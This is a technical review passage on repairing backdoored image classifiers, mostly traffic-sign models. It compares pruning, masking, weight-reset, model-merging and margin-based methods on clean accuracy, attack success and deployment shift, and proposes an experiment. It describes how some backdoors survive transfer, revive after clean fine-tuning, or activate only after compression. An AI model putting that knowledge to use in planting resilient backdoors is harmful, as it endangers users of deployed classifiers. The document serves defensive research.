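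Adding corrupted images to the retraining data recovered much, but not all, of the extra accuracy loss, and the test corruptions were of the same general types as those in training. A defender with clean photographs could add simulated fog and blur to them before fine-tuning a repaired model, but would have far less data.

Compression can also improve accuracy under shift. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six compression methods on CIFAR-10, using five network architectures and removing between 50% and 95% of the weights. They then tested the networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption. Two conventional methods, pruning a finished network before fine-tuning it and pruning gradually during training, made the networks less accurate on corrupted images, especially when they removed more weights. The other four consistently made networks more accurate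 on those images than unpruned ones.

Two of those four methods search a network with random weights for a smaller network that already classifies images well. Another resets the weights left after pruning to their values from early in training and trains them again. The last keeps the trained weights but repeats the original learning-rate schedule. All four need the training data, which the owner of a backdoored model either lacks or has only in poisoned form. Pruning a trained network and then fine-tuning it, the method closest to repair, reduced accuracy on shifted data.

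Liebenwein and colleagues used nearly the same procedure as the last of the successful methods, yet they found an extra loss of accuracy. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that earlier negative results may come from networks with too little spare capacity. This could explain the disagreement, since ResNet-20 is small, but neither group isolated the cause.

Papers from 2026 disagree about the general effect of pruning under shift. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) says that methods designed for unshifted data often fail under shift, and *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) warns of substantial losses on corrupted images when most of a network's weights have been removed. Both statements summarise earlier work. *TAPIOCA* (2026) presents new results that point the other way, from synthetic tasks whose coefficients could lie outside the training range. Removing layers didn't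 help within that range, but at three times the range, removing four layers lowered the error by about 18%. The researchers report the best layers to remove for each degree of shift, so a defender would need to know the shift in advance to choose layers this way.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to repair. CLP deletes only a few channels, whereas the largest losses under shift came from networks that had lost most of their weights. But ordinary pruning is meant to remove the least important parts, while CLP removes the most sensitive channels and C&C weakens the strongest components. CLP also does no retraining. In the margin model, the harm depends on how far margins fall, so removing a few badly chosen channels could do as much harm as removing many unimportant weights.

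### Sign classifiers moved to another country

Searches of preprints found no test of a backdoor-repaired model on corrupted or foreign traffic signs, so the claim that repair itself reduces accuracy more under deployment shift has only indirect support.

The closest studies each lack part of the comparison. *PromptFix* (2024) removed backdoors from language models while adapting them to film reviews, a different domain from the training data, so its results don't show what the repair alone would have cost in the new domain. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) repaired CLIP models with 250,000 captioned images from one collection and tested them on two others. It has no matching test on the first collection, so the extra cost due to the domain change can't be calculated. Wei and colleagues repaired models with brightness-shifted images, which tests an auxiliary-data gap rather than deployment shift.

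Gu and colleagues moved a backdoored network from US traffic signs to Swedish ones without repairing it. The backdoor survived, and neurons that had responded only to the trigger on US signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. An owner therefore can't count on new conditions to remove a backdoor that an incomplete repair left behind.

Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of those neurons before the transfer.

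| Multiplier | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by 15.5 points at the highest setting. These neurons must therefore have responded to something in the clean Swedish signs, since stronger input weights would otherwise have made no difference to clean accuracy. In the US network, they had seemed to respond only to the trigger. Removing them might lower accuracy on Swedish signs, or raise it if their response was misleading. Gu and colleagues didn't try removing them.

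A similar experiment in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) took models trained on German signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, a backdoor made by editing the weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the data, and a backdoor built into the network's structure survived. How well a backdoor survives a change of country therefore depends on the attack as well as the signs. In both transfer experiments, the user had labelled signs from the new country, so the models were adapted to the shift rather than just exposed to it in deployment.

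In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that CLP removed a backdoor from a network reused for a new task, but accuracy on that task fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. A network without the backdoor reached only 54.1%, so the repair may not have caused the drop.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would need only existing models, repair methods and kinds of image. It could start from the GTSRB set-up of Song and colleagues, who trained a PreActResNet18 on traffic signs scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, with BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors. Each backdoored model would need to be compared with a model trained the same way without a backdoor. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

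The ordinary domain would be the GTSRB test set. The simplest shifted domains are copies of its 12,630 images with simulated fog, darkness, blur and noise at several strengths. Pairing each shifted image with its original makes the comparison more precise.

Simulated corruptions aren't enough, however. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), a classifier trained on artificially worn signs did better on photographs of real damaged signs than one trained on common image corruptions. This suggests that common corruptions don't cover everything that happens to signs on the road. The experiment should therefore include real damaged signs, German signs photographed at night, and signs from another country such as Belgium.

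Some traffic sign classes don't exist in both countries, so researchers should test on foreign signs only from the classes that do. They should also recalculate the loss of clean accuracy from repair on German signs, using those classes in the same proportions as in the foreign test set. Otherwise, a difference caused by the mix of signs could be mistaken for an effect of the country.

The repairs should include CLP at a range of thresholds, C&C at several compression ratios, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning. Methods that need clean images should use German signs from the same source as the training data, so that a gap between the auxiliary and training data doesn't affect the result. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022) reports 39,209 training images in GTSRB, so holding back 5% would provide about 1,960.

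The researchers should choose all settings without looking at the shifted images, as an owner would have to. They should compare repairs that bring ASR on ordinary signs below the same limit, such as 5%. Otherwise, a method that leaves the backdoor untouched might lose no extra accuracy on the shifted images because it barely changed the model.

The main measurement is $E$ for each model, repair and domain. Because errors cluster by sign, its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of physical signs, about 421 in the GTSRB test set. If a repair made the model misclassify every photograph of 5% of these signs, the standard error of the accuracy loss would be about 1.1 percentage points. Training more models would help only partly, since they would all be tested on the same signs. An extra accuracy loss of a point or two would be hard to confirm without photographs of more signs.

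ASR also needs to be measured in every domain. In the invented network, removing only the square neuron left an ASR of 20%, because the trigger still worked on the 20 faded stop signs. If 60 of the 100 stop signs were faded, the same repaired network would have an ASR of 60%. So a repair that looks nearly complete on ordinary signs could leave a much more effective backdoor in another domain, and measuring clean accuracy would not detect it.

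Recording the margins would help explain any extra accuracy loss in fog. The researchers could take the average margin drop on ordinary signs, subtract it from the original model's margins in fog, and count how many more signs the model would misread. If the repaired model's actual increase in misread signs is close to that number, small margins are enough to explain the loss. A much larger increase would suggest that the repair removed features that matter especially in fog, as pruning seems to have done for noisy ImageNet photographs.

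Two controls would show whether backdoor removal is responsible. The first is random pruning. For each model that CLP repairs, the researchers would delete the same number of channels, chosen at random, from the same layers of the original. Because random deletion may do less damage on ordinary signs, they should also randomly prune a second copy until it loses as much accuracy on those signs as the CLP-repaired model. If this copy also loses as much accuracy in fog, the extra loss there comes from damage to the network in general, not from CLP's choice of channels.

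The second control is to repair the clean twins with the same settings. If they lose the same extra accuracy as the backdoored models, the repair procedure causes the loss, not the backdoor. An owner who repairs a model only as a precaution would then risk the same loss in fog as one whose model has a backdoor.

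## Masks, weight resets and model merging as ways to keep accuracy

CLP and C&C lower clean accuracy partly because they delete or weaken parts of the network that it also uses to classify clean images. Selecting which parts to change more carefully, or changing them less, could preserve more accuracy. The methods below do one or both, and most of them need some clean images from the same source as the training data.

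### Learning which neurons to remove

Wu and Wang's ANP (Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 2021) gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights. It trains only these mask values, on a small set of clean images, and leaves the weights themselves alone. With $w$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases (the constants that neurons add), $m$ for the mask and $L$ for the loss on the clean images, it solves

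$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary clean loss. In the second, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are small changes to the neurons, at most $\varepsilon$ in size, that raise the loss as much as possible. In a backdoored model, such changes can push clean images into the target class without any trigger, so the second term stays large as long as the neurons responsible have high mask values. After training, ANP sets to zero every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold.

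The weight $\alpha$ controls how much clean accuracy the defender will give up. Suppose keeping a suspect neuron gives a clean loss of 0.1 and a perturbed loss of 2.0, while removing it gives 0.3 and 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the weighted totals are 1.62 for keeping and 0.70 for removing, so ANP removes the neuron. At $\alpha = 0.9$ they are 0.29 and 0.35, so ANP keeps it.

The limit $\varepsilon$ and the pruning threshold matter too, and published results for ANP vary widely. On GTSRB, Iwahana and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and both $\varepsilon$ and the threshold to 0.4. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.2%, and ASR was still 59.4%. ANP did far better on both accuracy and ASR when Song and colleagues applied it to their sign models, but they used the trigger to choose among candidate repairs.

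The results for Tiny ImageNet disagree just as much. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, ANP lost 25.3 points of accuracy and left ASR at 80.9%. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4.2 points and an ASR of 20.3%. The networks and attacks differed somewhat, but ANP's settings probably account for much of the gap. Defenders who use a learned mask therefore still face the problem that CLP's threshold $u$ posed.

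### Resetting weights instead of deleting neurons

TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense), which the same group published in 2024, works on individual weights:

1. Train a copy of the model to do badly on clean images, a process called unlearning.
2. Measure how far each neuron's weights moved.
3. Take the 15% of neurons that moved most, and reset to zero the 70% of their weights that moved most.
4. Fine-tune the model on clean images.

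The measure in step 2 is the neuron weight change,

$$\mathrm{NWC}_j = \|\theta^{\text{unlearned}}_j - \theta^{\text{backdoored}}_j\|_1,$$

which adds up the absolute changes in all the weights of neuron $j$. Lin and colleagues report that neurons that move a lot when a model unlearns clean images also tend to move a lot when it unlearns poisoned ones. A defender who has no poisoned images can therefore use clean ones to find suspects.

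Pruning a neuron removes everything it does, and the neuron usually stays at zero. A reset clears only some of its weights, and later training can give them new values. Suppose the yellow neuron in the invented network had one incoming weight for the centre of a priority-road sign and another for a yellow square on a stop sign. Pruning would remove both, while a reset that targeted the right weight could clear the second and keep the first. With the settings above, TSBD resets about a tenth of the weights (15% × 70%), if the neurons have similar numbers of weights.

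The available results for TSBD on traffic signs are poor, though they come from an incomplete version of the method. Iwahana and colleagues replaced TSBD's own form of fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning because the original sharply reduced accuracy in their tests. On GTSRB, this version lost only 1.1 points of accuracy but left an average ASR of 75%. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, accuracy fell to 29.2% and ASR was still 91.4%.

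### Merging the pruned model with the backdoored one

Fine-tuning is the usual way to recover accuracy after pruning, but it needs clean images. Lin and colleagues' 2025 method, OTBR (Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing), uses the backdoored model itself as the source of the lost accuracy. It first makes the model unlearn random noise with random labels, which needs no real data, and prunes the neurons with the largest weight changes. It then merges the pruned model with the original:

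$$\theta^* = \lambda\,\tilde\theta_{\text{pruned}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

Averaging a repaired network's weights with those of the original can restore accuracy without bringing back the backdoor. The invented two-sign network illustrates this. Without its square and yellow neurons, the network has 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of zero, and the weights of this version can be averaged with those of the original.

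| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original network) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 (pruned network) | 90% | 0% |

At $\lambda = 0.7$, the square and yellow neurons return at 30% of their old strength. That is enough to classify a snowy priority-road sign correctly, because no other neuron counteracts the yellow one there, but too little for the trigger to outweigh the red neuron. Merging works here because the clean task requires less strength from the deleted neurons than the attack does.

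If the backdoor were stronger, with a weight of 6 instead of 2 on the square neuron, no value of $\lambda$ would give both 100% accuracy and an ASR of zero.

Lin and colleagues therefore align the two models before they average them. For each layer, they measure how much every neuron in the pruned model differs from every neuron in the backdoored one. They then use optimal transport to distribute the pruned model's neurons across the backdoored model's positions, keeping the total difference between matched neurons as small as possible. Each pruned-model neuron contributes an equal amount, and each position receives an amount proportional to its weight change. The emptied positions had the largest changes, so they receive the most. Averaging then mixes a suspect neuron with clean neurons that resemble it, whereas plain merging would mix it with zeros.

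A test on CIFAR-10 compared three versions. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | No repair | Pruned only | Plain merging | Aligned merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
| Low Frequency | 93.2 / 99.3 | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
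| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |

Pruning alone removed the backdoor but ruined the accuracy of three of the four models. Plain merging recovered nearly all the accuracy but also brought back much of the backdoor. Aligned merging recovered slightly less accuracy and kept the attack success rate below 10%. This comparison is good evidence that alignment dilutes the backdoor, though Lin and colleagues describe their explanation of why it does so as a possible one.

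OTBR lost 3.0 points of accuracy on average across 16 combinations of attack and dataset. The largest loss was 7.6 points, against SSBA on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues count all 16 repairs as successes, by a standard that allows a loss of almost 10 points and an ASR of almost 20%. They found that $\lambda$ still trades off accuracy against a lower ASR, and suggest a value between 0.4 and 0.8. They did not test traffic signs, so these results don't show whether the merged model would keep the fine distinctions between speed-limit signs.

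### Training against the trigger's effect

Iwahana and colleagues proposed a way to repair a model without deleting any part of it. Their method estimates the trigger-activated change, which is how far each neuron's output in the last layer before classification moves when the trigger appears. It then trains the model to give the right answer despite that change.

A defender can't measure the change without the trigger, so the method looks for a substitute. Let $h_i$ be the last-layer features of clean image $i$ and $w_j$ the final weights for class $j$. For each class $k$, the method finds the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would make the model assign every clean image to that class:

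$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top (h_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k.$$

A backdoor makes the target class easy to reach from anywhere, so its shift should be unusually short. On GTSRB, the target class's shift was between 2.7 and 4.7 standard deviations shorter than average in all six attacks. No other class went beyond 1.5, nor did any class in a model without a backdoor, so the method, with its cutoff of 2, would have left that model unchanged.

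Once it has identified the target class $p$, the method fine-tunes the model with the loss

$$\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(g(h_i + s_p), y_i\big),$$

where $g$ is the final layer. The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second trains the model to recognise the picture even after the shift. A higher $\beta$ lowers both ASR and clean accuracy, so this method also has a trade-off, but it was mild on traffic signs. With 5% of the training data and $\beta = 2$, accuracy on GTSRB fell from 94.2% to 93.9%, or about 37 test images, and ASR fell to 2.4%. SAU, which trains on adversarial examples, reached an even lower ASR of 0.1% on the same models but lost 1.4 points.

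With only 1% of the training data, accuracy on GTSRB traffic signs fell to 70.2%, although the attack success rate (ASR) was zero. With 1% of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. That share of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, or 50 per class, while for GTSRB it is about 390 images, an average of nine per sign and about two of the rarest. When a task has many classes of uneven size, a defender can therefore tell little from the percentage alone about whether there is enough clean data.

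### Accuracy kept with a few dozen clean images

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, report a better result with less data. Their method, LMR, which they presented at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the model unlearn a few clean images until it is close to guessing. The class that it still favours most is the suspected target, $c$.
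2. Train the model on clean images from all other classes until its score for $c$ lies well below its highest other score.
3. Find the inputs to the final layer whose weights for class $c$ changed most in step 2, and prune them.
4. Fine-tune briefly on clean images to restore class $c$, and keep the pruned inputs at zero.

With $z_j$ for the score of class $j$, step 2 adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j + m_1\big),$$

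where $m_1$ is the margin to reach, usually 3. Suppose a clean stop sign scores 8 for "stop" and 6 for "priority road", and the trigger adds 2.5 to "priority road". The attack succeeds, by 8.5 to 8. If training first lowers the clean score for "priority road" to 5, the same trigger brings it only to 7.5, and the model still answers "stop".

With a clean set that Yang and colleagues describe as 1% of the data, average accuracy over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.6% to 95.0%, and ASR from 96.8% to 0.5%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over seven attacks, and ASR fell to 0.7%. They also claim good results with 0.1% of the data, which would be 50 images on CIFAR-10. In one test, ten images brought ASR down to about 0.5%, and more images mainly improved accuracy. This matches the result for signs above, where too little data reduced accuracy but did not leave the backdoor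 in place.

Accuracy rose by 2.4 points for WaNet and 1.4 for LIRA, an attack with an almost invisible trigger. These two models started with the lowest accuracy of the nine, at about 93%, while most of the others started above 96%. Yang and colleagues had inserted each backdoor into a clean model that was already accurate, so these two attacks had probably lowered the model's accuracy and the repair restored some of it. Even after repair, both models were less accurate than most of the others had been before repair.

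The best evidence against a fixed trade-off comes from a smaller experiment with BadNets on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate so low that ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 92.7%, and then raised the margin.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Margin of 1 | 96.3% | 69.6% |
| Margin of 2 | 96.2% | 42.8% |
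| Margin of 5 | 96.2% | 36.0% |
| Margin of 10 | 96.4% | 4.8% |
| Margin of 10, with a further term that protects unclear cases | 96.3% | 0.7% |

ASR fell by 92 points between the second row and the last, while accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Removing a backdoor therefore does not always reduce accuracy. For this model, at least, the backdoor and the clean task were separable.

LMR can still reduce accuracy if the defender chooses its settings carelessly. When the researchers varied the weight of the margin penalty between 0.5 and 3, accuracy ranged from 83.7% to 94.4%, although ASR stayed below 0.4%. Choosing this weight is much easier than choosing CLP's $u$, because the defender has clean images and can measure accuracy on them.

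Accuracy on the target class is worth checking separately, since step 2 may continue until the model recognises that class no better than by chance. Step 4 clearly restored most of this accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the average did not fall by the nearly 10 points that losing a whole class would cause. On GTSRB, the model could lose a rare sign with little change in the average. Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, but not on traffic signs.

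### Repairs that lower ASR by ruining the model

Other recent results look much more like a trade-off between backdoor removal and clean accuracy. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) compared five repair methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, with four architectures and three attacks. Each method received clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set.

| Repair | Mean ASR | Median ASR | Clean accuracy |
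|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| NAD | 12.7% | 9.8% | 64.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 32.6% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| ANP | 32.2% | 9.3% | 76.9% |
| Arazzi and Nocera's method | 19.9% | 9.7% | 78.2% |

On average, I-BAU and NAD removed more of the backdoor but lost far more accuracy, while the two pruning methods kept accuracy but left about a third of attacks working. This tradeoff is weaker in the medians. ANP's median ASR is slightly lower than NAD's, and its accuracy is 12 points higher. In a typical model, then, ANP removed the backdoor about as well as NAD and lost less accuracy. Its mean ASR is high because of the models where it failed.

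The collapse in accuracy also depends on how researchers run a method. On Tiny ImageNet, Lin and colleagues found the reverse for I-BAU, which lost only 4.3 points of accuracy but left an ASR of 85%. I-BAU can evidently fail either by losing accuracy or by leaving the backdoor in place, so its low ASR in the table doesn't prove that a thorough repair has to lower accuracy by 20 points.

Arazzi and Nocera's own method trains a small low-rank adapter with 8,000 to 16,000 parameters and leaves the original weights frozen. To find the target class, it first fits an adapter to each class in turn, on the assumption that a class with a planted shortcut needs an unusually small change. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and trains the adapter to suppress the trigger's effect. On GTSRB, accuracy after this repair was between 90% and 94%, and ASR was 7.2% for BadNets, 3.2% for Blended and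 18.4% for WaNet. These figures and those in the table cover only models whose target class was identified correctly, which favours the method.

Repair seems to preserve much more accuracy when the target class is known. In a reference test with BadNets, Arazzi and Nocera's repair lowered accuracy by 0.1 points when they gave it the right class and by 17.4 points when it treated all ten classes as possible targets. In a similar test, Iwahana and colleagues trained against the shifts for all classes in random order, which lowered accuracy by an extra 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on Tiny ImageNet, but by almost nothing on traffic signs.

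Accuracy is also easier to keep if a method can leave a model that has no backdoor unchanged. In Arazzi and Nocera's tests on clean CIFAR-10 models, NAD and I-BAU lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. Their method repairs a model only when two separate searches identify the same target class. It wrongly repaired 12 of 48 clean models, lowering accuracy by an average of 2.7 points and never by more than 4.7.

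### When a low ASR does not last

All these comparisons measure ASR immediately after the repair. Iwahana and colleagues also used their estimated shift to choose which neurons to prune, then fine-tuned the pruned models on clean images. The averages below cover six attacks and list clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset | No repair | Pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Training against the shift |
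|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.73 / 99.71 | 90.69 / 46.02 | 93.52 / 47.87 | 92.24 / 2.43 |
| GTSRB | 94.23 / 98.95 | 93.91 / 34.95 | 94.77 / 58.66 | 93.94 / 2.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.16 / 99.82 | 58.41 / 16.84 | 58.94 / 0.17 | 58.88 / 0.41 |

The averages don't show that, in some cases, fine-tuning after pruning restored the backdoor almost completely. An owner who measured only clean accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy improved at the same time. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, pruning lowered ASR to 37.7%, and fine-tuning then raised accuracy by 4.8 points and ASR to 100%. For BadNets on GTSRB, pruning lowered ASR to 0.3% and accuracy by 0.6 points. Fine-tuning recovered that accuracy, equivalent to about 72 test images, but raised ASR to 98.8%.

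Training on clean images can revive a backdoor in this way if the repair has removed only part of it. In the invented network, removing the square neuron alone leaves an ASR of 20% and a clean accuracy of 100%. Of the clean images that depend on the yellow neuron, snowy priority-road signs are still classified with the least confidence, so further training might raise the neuron's weight from 4 to 6 to increase that confidence. Clean accuracy stays at 100%, but a bright stop sign with the trigger now scores 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the network classifies it as "priority road". ASR returns to 100%, even though no training image contained the trigger.

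Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. On Tiny ImageNet it nearly eliminated what remained of the backdoor after pruning, and for LIRA it lowered ASR from 68.4% to 0.2%. The outcome probably depends on whether the trigger also activates the features that training strengthens, and an owner without the trigger cannot check this.

Yang and colleagues also tested a backdoor that activates only when the model is compressed, in this case by pruning. ASR was 0.4% before pruning and 99.99% after they pruned half the network. When they applied LMR first, ASR after pruning was 1.5%. Arazzi and Nocera tested another attack, in which a hard-to-see trigger covers the whole image. ASR swung between 0% and 100% from one round of repair training to the next and never settled at 0%.

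A low ASR therefore describes only how a model behaves now, and the weights may still hold most of what the backdoor needs. Min and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about repair methods in general, because models that seem clean can quickly recover their backdoors with further training. Tests that retrain a model on poisoned images need a comparison, since any model can learn a backdoor from such images. If a repaired model learns it much faster than a model that never had one, some of the old backdoor has survived. If the backdoor returns after training on clean images alone, as BadNets did on the traffic signs, no comparison is needed.

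If an owner wants to adapt a sign classifier to another country or shrink it for a small device, it is safer to repair the model last, because later fine-tuning or compression can undo the repair without visibly changing clean accuracy.
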